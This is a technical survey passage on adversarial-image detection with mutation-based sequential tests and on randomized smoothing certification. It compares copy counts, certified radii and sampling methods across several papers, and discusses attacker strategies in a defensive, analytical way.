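The choice of threshold also explains why a test with a 5% error limit has an FPR of 26%. The limit applies to how often the test misjudges whether an image's flip rate is above the threshold. Many clean images have flip rates above the clean average, so the test flags them when it measures their flip rates correctly. The FPR also excludes clean images that the network misclassifies, because the researchers count them as adversarial. These images make up almost a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. If the detector flags about nine in ten of them, roughly a third of all unattacked images would raise an alarm.

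Making each altered network with the neuron method takes about 16 seconds, so making 500 takes a little over two hours. After that, each pass takes 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds, and Wang and colleagues report reaching a verdict within 0.1 seconds.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *GGT*, retested the method with a limit of 100 networks. It detected 74.7% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on SVHN. They then replaced the altered networks with ones pruned to about 5% of their connections and retrained. These detected 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, using about 30 networks on average. Each pruned network needs 5.2% of the original's operations, so running 30 takes about as much arithmetic as 1.6 passes through the original, if the hardware can skip the missing connections.

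The pruned networks also did better on attacked images that the classifier had labelled with over 90% confidence. With a limit of 20 networks, they caught about 61% of these, while the original method caught almost none. The original method failed partly because of the sequential test's settings. Each flip moves the ratio so little that the detector can't flag an image unless its label flips in at least 15 of the 20 networks.

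### When the flip rates are unknown

Wald's test needs a flip rate for clean images and another for attacks. An operator can measure the clean rate in advance, but not the attack rate, because attacks differ and new ones appear. For this reason, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) test against the clean rate alone in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*. Their detector, nMutant, applies a sequential test to altered copies of the image. On CIFAR-10 it caught about 56% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and 70% to 73% of FGSM attacks, while passing about 98% of correctly labelled clean images.

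The paper reports an average of 24 to 48 copies for those clean images, which is fewer than the test it describes allows. At the paper's clean rate of 24.18%, an image would need at least 460 copies without a flip to pass with the narrowest gap between the two hypotheses, and at least 114 with the widest. The program must have used other settings, so its copy counts are a poor guide to how much computation the test takes. Yadav and colleagues compare PERT with nMutant's published detection rates, which come from a different network.

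A sequential test can end up saving no copies if the attack's flip rate is guessed wrong. In a coin-tossing example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a sequential test to distinguish a heads rate of 50% from one of 60% averages about 138 tosses, roughly half as many as the fixed test needs. When the true rate is 55%, the average rises to 234.5. In the running example, if the attack's flip probability were 0.15, the sequential test would need more than 25 copies on average and would catch about 27% of such attacks, compared with 32% for the fixed test with 25 copies.

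One remedy is to average the likelihood ratio over many possible attack rates. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) does this to detect attacks on deployed AI systems, and the test's false-alarm guarantee requires only an upper limit on the rate without an attack. In an image detector, however, the test would use the maximum number of copies for every clean image that passes, because it has no lower threshold. The upper limit would also have to hold for every clean image, including the few that flip easily.

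Variation between images limits Wald's test too. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 1% of clean images flip as often as typical attacks and 5% of attacks flip as rarely as typical clean images. A sequential test designed for 1% error rates would then have an FPR of about 1.5% and miss about 6% of attacks. Stricter thresholds would require more copies but still wouldn't separate these images.

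### Fewer passes, longer waits

A GPU can run all the copies of a fixed test together, but a sequential test needs some results before it can continue. At the speeds Gao and colleagues measured on a small traffic-sign network, 25 copies would take about 8.4 milliseconds in one batch, while 14 copies run one after another would take 65 milliseconds.

Testing the copies in rounds of ten is a reasonable compromise. In the running example, this raises the average for clean images from 14 copies to 16, and 60% of clean images finish in one round. The average wait would be about 9.6 milliseconds, still slightly longer than for the fixed test. With large networks and images, a few copies use the chip's full capacity, so fewer passes save time. When many images are waiting, a program can also fill each batch with copies from different images. This keeps the chip busy, although each image still waits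 for its own rounds.

Early stopping also means that an attacker has to keep the label steady on fewer copies. In the running example, an image passes if its first ten copies keep their label. If the detector uses the same noise patterns every time, an attacker can concentrate on those ten. APERT usually stops after about three copies, so an attacked image whose output stays steady for that long would normally pass. The response time may also help the attacker, because a quick pass shows that the image was far from raising an alarm.

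An attacker could also try to waste computation by sending images that keep the test undecided. In the example, the test takes longest when the flip probability is about 0.18, because the ratio then drifts towards neither threshold. Such an image would use roughly twice as many copies as an ordinary clean one, and capping the number of copies limits the waste further.

Yadav and colleagues did not test an attack designed against PERT or APERT. Chen and colleagues argue that using many networks makes a detector harder to attack, but their high-confidence images came from ordinary attacks. Carlini and Wagner's success against the dropout detector, which also compares many versions of a network, is a reason to doubt that argument.

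### Scaling up to ImageNet

None of these detectors has results on ImageNet. Yadav and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, both groups led by Wang used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

PERT's method of making copies would need some redesign for ImageNet. An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, and the last third of its components would be about 49,000 directions. Storing them would take about 30 gigabytes, and combining them into noise for one copy would take 7.4 billion multiplications, more than a ResNet-50 pass. But the noise does not depend on the image, so an operator could prepare a set of patterns once and reuse them. The problem with the altered networks is memory, since 500 versions of ResNet-50 would take about 51 gigabytes.

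Comparing the stopping rules themselves would take much less work. An operator who has already run 50 copies of each ImageNet validation image and saved the labels can apply the first-flip rule, Wald's test or any other rule based on flips to those labels without running the model again.

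## How a certified radius shrinks with fewer copies: randomized smoothing on ImageNet

Randomized smoothing also runs noisy copies of an image through a network, but it classifies the image instead of detecting attacks. It returns the label that wins a majority vote over the copies, or abstains if the vote is too close. With enough copies, it can also certify, at a stated level of confidence, a radius around the image within which that label provably stays the same. An exact formula links this radius to the number of copies, so the effect of using fewer is easier to calculate than for any detector.

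### From votes to a radius

Most later work builds on the procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The smoothed classifier gives an image the label that the network chooses most often under this noise. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy that label. If the network also gives the unaltered image that label, p_A is 1 minus the flip probability p(x).

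The label of the smoothed classifier cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The formula needs a p_A above one half.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues considered every network that would give 90% of the original's noisy copies the winning label, and worked out which is most vulnerable to attack. An attack shifts all the copies by the same amount in the same direction, and the most vulnerable network has a flat class boundary at right angles to that direction. Shifting the copies a distance d towards the boundary leaves the winning label with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, an attack of size 0.25 still leaves it with 78% of the copies, and it takes an attack of size 0.64 to bring it down to half. Huang and colleagues assumed such a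 boundary for their 50-copy detector, whereas Cohen and colleagues proved that it is the worst case, so their result holds for a real network with boundaries of any shape.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify a small first set of copies, usually 100, and note the most common label.
2. Classify n new copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that label.
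3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A. At 99.9% confidence, this is the value of p_A at which a count at least this high would occur only once in 1,000 runs.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it in place of p_A to calculate the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the label that won the first vote may have won partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would include that luck in the estimate.

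### The radius for 100 to 100,000 copies

In the best case, all n copies agree. The lower bound on p_A then satisfies p_A^n = 0.001, so the radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). The table compares this case with an image on which 90% of the copies agree. The last column shows the share of votes needed to avoid an abstention.

| Copies | Radius, all agree | Radius, 90% agree | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
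| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ | 66% |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ | 55% |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ | 51.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ | 50.5% |

When 90% of the copies agree, the radius cannot exceed 1.28σ, and 1,000 copies give 87% of that limit. When all of them agree, the radius has no such limit, since p_A could be 1 and the true radius infinite. Each tenfold increase in n then adds between 0.6σ and 1σ. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous copies, roughly twice the number that Cohen and colleagues mention. Nine unanimous copies are too few to certify any radius at this confidence level, because nine fair coin tosses all come up heads more often than once in 1,000 tries.

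Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds for a ResNet-50 on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 images. The full validation set would take 64 days at that speed and require 5 billion passes, about 390 times as many as a detector that makes 256 copies. Even a B200, at the speed NVIDIA lists for ViT Base, would take six days.

The table below gives three of their ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the method labels correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius. The last column follows from the formula for unanimous copies.

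| Radius | σ | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Fewest copies that could certify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 301 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% | 5,114 |

With 100 copies, all three certified accuracies would be zero. With 1,000, the radius can't exceed 2.46, so the third would still be zero, and the first two would be somewhat lower than in the table.

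The noise is much stronger than most detectors use. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 steps out of 255, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Accuracy still falls as σ rises. The radii are small compared with the L2 distance of 3.0 that an L-infinity attack of 2/255 can reach on ImageNet. A radius of 0.5 covers every L-infinity attack only up to about a third of a step, although it also covers larger changes to a few pixels.

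### Attackers who know the method

Attackers beat the log-odds test by pushing its score into the range that is normal for clean images. Smoothing has no comparable weakness within the certified radius, because the proof holds however the attacker chose the perturbation. Even an attacker with the network's weights, the noise level and unlimited computing power can't change the smoothed label there.

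The certificate is also useful when an incoming image may already have been altered. If the image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker is limited to a perturbation smaller than that, the original must have had the same smoothed label, so if the label is wrong, the attack didn't cause the error.

Classifying an image under the guarantee takes far fewer copies than certifying its radius. Within the true radius, an attacked image has the same smoothed label as the original. With a probability of at least 99.9%, a vote over 100 copies either returns that label or abstains. An operator could therefore certify a few hundred test images once, to learn how far the protection usually extends, and then classify each incoming image with 100 copies, though without knowing that image's radius. On ImageNet, such a vote took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, with an accuracy of 65% at σ = 0.25.

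Fewer copies lead to more abstentions. In the same test, the vote abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can also force abstentions with a change just inside the radius that makes the vote nearly a tie. If only two labels receive votes, a 100-copy vote needs at least 67 for one of them to avoid abstaining. In the worst case, the winning label's probability falls to 67% at 0.44σ short of the full radius, and between that point and the radius the system may abstain about half the time or more. With 10,000 copies, this distance shrinks to about 0.04σ. A 100-copy vote is therefore easier to disrupt, though an attacker still can't reliably make it return a wrong label.

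The 99.9% confidence level applies to each run, so an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. The Clopper-Pearson bound also assumes that the noise is independent of the image, so the noise must be unpredictable. Fixed noise patterns protect a detector against resubmitted images, but an attacker who learned them could design an image around them and undermine the guarantee.

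### What a hundredfold cut costs

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured the average certified radius for different numbers of copies. They used Cohen and colleagues' published networks and every hundredth ImageNet image, at 99.9% confidence.

| σ | 25 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
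|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| 0.5 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |
| 1.0 | 0.189 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

The radius is 18% to 30% smaller with 1,000 copies than in the last column, and 51% to 56% smaller with 100 copies. The paper's abstract gives the usual loss as about 20% for a cut of "one or two orders of magnitude". Going by the column headings, that figure fits a tenfold cut but not a hundredfold one.

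However, the last heading is probably wrong. In the text, Seferis and colleagues attribute the loss of about half on ImageNet to a cut from 100,000 copies to 100. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) also reports an average radius of exactly 0.875 for an ImageNet network trained in the same way, with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies. If the last column shows results for 100,000 copies, a hundredfold cut to 1,000 reduces the radius by 18% to 30%, which roughly matches the abstract.

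The 18% loss may also be too low. Going from 500 to 1,000 copies raised the radius by about 10% at the other two noise levels but by 28% at σ = 0.5, so the radius of 0.602 at 1,000 copies could be a misprint. With a 10% increase, the radius would be about 0.52 and the loss close to 30%.

A hundredfold cut can be fairly cheap because the estimate was so precise to begin with. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound lies about 3.09 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) below p_A. Seferis and colleagues combine this with an approximation of Φ⁻¹ and find that, for images with p_A above 0.8, the average radius is about

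1 − 1.64 × 3.09/√n

of what unlimited copies would give. That is 98% for 100,000 copies, 95% for 10,000, 84% for 1,000 and 49% for 100. A hundredfold cut always makes the shortfall ten times as large. Starting from 100,000 copies, it grows from 1.6% to 16%. Starting from 10,000, it grows from 5% to 51%. The saving therefore depends on the starting point, and it can't be repeated.

The formula predicts that cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 shrinks the certified radius by 15%, which is less than the loss measured on ImageNet. A likely reason is that the formula underestimates the loss for images whose copies nearly all get the same label. It treats the proportional loss as nearly the same for every image with p_A above 0.8, but in the best case, where all copies agree, the radius falls from 3.81σ to 2.46σ, a loss of 35%. The researchers' plots show that most images have a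 p_A close to 1.

They also derive a limit of 3.09/√n on the loss of certified accuracy at any radius, assuming p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. This is about 10 percentage points for 1,000 copies and 31 for 100. The measured average losses were smaller, but averages over radii can hide the sudden drop to zero at the largest radius that n copies allow. An operator who needs a particular radius should therefore first check that n copies can certify it.

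An operator can also use the formula to avoid running unnecessary copies. After 1,000 copies, they can solve it for p_A and predict how much another 99,000 would increase the certified radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) refines these results and applies them to models that take both images and text.

### Different budgets for different images

With a fixed n, every image gets the same number of copies. Varying n can reduce the total, but by how much depends on what the operator needs to know. Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether the radius is at least some value r chosen in advance, and for many images relatively few copies are enough to determine this.

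Horváth and colleagues test whether a radius r can be certified in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, drawing new copies at each stage. The procedure stops if the lower bound on p_A is high enough to certify r, or if an upper bound shows that further copies would almost certainly fail to do so. Because each of the four stages could give a wrong result by chance, each may use only a quarter of the permitted error, 0.025% instead of 0.1%. This adjustment is called the Bonferroni correction. The last stage has 120,000 copies because, with 100,000, the stricter confidence level would lower the largest radius the method could certify.

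On CIFAR-10, with one network and both r and σ set to 0.25, the method used about 2,950 copies per image on average, 34 times fewer than the fixed procedure's 100,000. The first 100 copies were enough to decide 84.8% of the images, and only 1.8% reached the last stage. That 1.8% accounts for about 80% of the copies used, so an operator willing to abstain on those images could avoid most of the remaining sampling.

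For a radius of 0.75, the saving was only about fivefold. That radius is 3σ, and certifying it at the stricter confidence level takes more than 6,000 copies, even if the classifier gives them all the same label. The first two stages use fewer copies, so they can only reject images.

Horváth and colleagues also raise p_A by averaging the logits of several networks, which makes the vote more consistent. On ImageNet at σ = 1, averaging three ResNet-50s increased the average radius from 0.875 to 0.968. Each copy then takes three passes, but no number of extra copies could produce the same gain for an image whose p_A is well below 1. In one CIFAR-10 example based on their model of the logits, 50 networks raised the expected radius by 191%, while 50 times as many copies through a single network raised it by 28%.

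Checking after every copy, or nearly so, saves more than checking in four stages. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every moment of the run simultaneously. The operator can stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. Voráček builds them in two ways:

- The doubling method updates the bound after 1, 2, 4, 8 copies and so on, and divides the permitted error among these checks.
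- The betting method imagines a gambler who bets on the label of each copy. For every candidate value of p_A there is a game whose odds are fair if that value is correct. Multiplying the stake by 1,000 in a fair game has a probability of at most 0.1%, so when the gambler manages it, the method discards that value.

The betting strategy is closely related to Wald's test, but it estimates the vote share as it runs instead of needing it in advance. The table shows the average number of copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image had a given radius.

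| Radius | Staged sampling | Doubling | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Betting used 1.7 to 3.7 times fewer copies than staged sampling. The time per image fell by less, from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds at the smallest radius and from 0.23 to 0.17 seconds at the middle radius.

#### When the radius itself matters

Much of the saving disappears if the operator wants to estimate the radius rather than test a particular value. Voráček's two methods needed just under 50,000 copies on average to narrow p_A to an interval 0.02 wide, and almost 200,000 for an interval 0.01 wide.

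Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, reduce this computing time by accepting a small loss of radius on each image. They classify a small first set of copies to get a rough range for p_A, then use a precomputed table to find the smallest n that keeps the radius within a chosen distance of the radius certified with 100,000 copies. With a permitted loss of 0.05 on ImageNet at σ = 1, this cut the total time from 962 minutes to 250. The average radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when they spent the same total time but gave every image an equal, reduced number of copies.

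Their method tends to give more copies to images with clearer votes. In one example, it assigns 35,000 copies to an image with a p_A of 0.51 and 65,000 to one with a p_A of 0.99. A detector with a stopping rule would do the reverse and pass the second image after a few copies. Their method uses more copies for the second image because Φ⁻¹ rises so steeply near 1 that a tiny error in p_A greatly reduces the certified radius.

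Voráček points out that the limit on the lost radius is only approximate. The procedure of Chen and colleagues also counts the first copies again in the final vote, after using their labels to help decide how many more to draw. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't account for this reuse. Drawing a new set for the final count would fix the problem but require a few extra copies.

### More radius from the same votes

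With n copies there are only n + 1 possible counts, so the standard bound has to be slightly too conservative for most values of p_A. Voráček corrects this with a random number w between 0 and 1. When the copies are unanimous, the bound becomes (0.001/w)^(1/n) instead of 0.001^(1/n). With 100 copies and w = 0.5, this raises the largest radius from 1.50σ to 1.55σ. No other valid interval does better on average, but the same votes can now produce different radii. About once in 1,000 unanimous votes, w is so small that the bound reaches 1 and the certified radius is infinite. This is statistically sound because the method's permitted error rate is also 1 in 1,000, but it would be awkward to explain in a safety report.

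A second loss comes from treating every vote against the winner as a vote for a single rival. On ImageNet the other votes may be spread over dozens of classes. Cohen and colleagues' full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the second most common label:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.10, this gives a radius of 0.58σ, while the simpler formula gives none because p_A is below one half. But the operator doesn't know in advance which class is second. The safe approach is to bound the probability of each of the 1,000 classes and divide the permitted error by 1,000, which widens every interval.

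In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of bounds. They use the first 100 copies to group the classes into the leader, the runner-up and everything else. If the last group has more votes than the runner-up, they split classes off from it until it no longer does. This usually leaves three to five groups, and they divide the permitted error by that number. With 10,000 unanimous copies, correcting for 1,000 classes lowers the largest radius from 3.20σ to 2.99σ, while correcting for four groups lowers it only to 3.15σ.

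They tested the method on 500 ImageNet images with 10,000 copies each. It nearly matched the better of the two older methods across the range of radii, without any extra passes. They also show that some earlier work, including Voráček's, divided the error incorrectly when using p_B. Voráček's results above avoid the problem because they use the simpler formula.

Delattre and colleagues propose a still larger radius based on how quickly the network's output can change near the image. They estimate this rate by searching for steep directions, and the search may miss the steepest one. They present the radius as an explanation of why smoothed networks resist attacks better than their certificates suggest, not as a certificate.

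### Predicting the vote instead of holding it

Two methods published in 2026 replace most or all of the noisy passes for each new image. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the image through the network once and treat most of the network as linear near that point. They then calculate how noise should spread the logits and draw random votes from that distribution. This cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

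The Clopper-Pearson bound in this method covers the randomness of the simulated votes but not the error from treating the network as linear, which could be large for noise as strong as smoothing uses. Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, even for networks trained without noise. This result calls for caution because ordinary smoothing with 100,000 real copies already measures p_A closely. A method that certifies many more images at moderate radii, with the same network and noise, has probably overestimated p_A.

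Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network to predict the vote. They first run 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the classifier and record each class's share of the votes. The second network starts as a duplicate of the classifier and learns to predict these shares from the unaltered image. Because its predictions can be too high, the researchers calibrate them on images held out from training, comparing each predicted p_A with a lower bound from real votes. They choose a correction large enough to cover the excess on a set share of these images, and subtract it from every later prediction before calculating the radius.

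A new image then takes one pass instead of 10,000. The table shows the share of images that each method labelled correctly and certified at a radius above zero.

| Dataset | 10,000 copies | RRISE, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

The main comparison uses a confidence level of 75% for both methods, far below the usual 99.9%. At 75%, three unanimous copies can certify a radius above zero, and 100 can certify up to 2.2σ. Most of the 10,000 copies were therefore unnecessary for the figures in the table, and it would be fairer to compare RRISE with a vote of perhaps 100 copies. Park and colleagues also tested RRISE at stricter levels, up to 99%.

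The two methods also give different kinds of guarantee. Sampling certifies each image individually, however the image was produced. The guarantee from Park and colleagues is an average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, which excludes attacked images, and at 75% confidence up to a quarter of the radii may be too large. The radius also describes the smoothed classifier, while the system returns the second network's label. For a clean image with a positive radius, the two labels agree with the stated confidence. If an attacker then alters the image within that radius, only the smoothed classifier's label is sure to stay the same. The second network is an ordinary network that runs without added noise, so an attack might change its label. An operator who wants protection against attacks would still have to take a vote over real copies of each incoming image.

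RRISE seems better suited to estimating how robust a classifier is on a large collection of ordinary images, but even there the preparation takes a great deal of computation. Compared with voting on 10,000 copies per image, RRISE saved enough computation to make up for the preparation after 50,000 to 100,000 images, roughly the size of the training sets. Park and colleagues did not test it on the full ImageNet. Recording 10,000 votes for each of the 1.28 million training images would take 12.8 billion passes, or about 16 days on a B200 at the ViT Base speed. RRISE would make up for that computation after about 1.3 million images compared with a 10,000-copy vote, and after about 130 million compared with a 100-copy vote.
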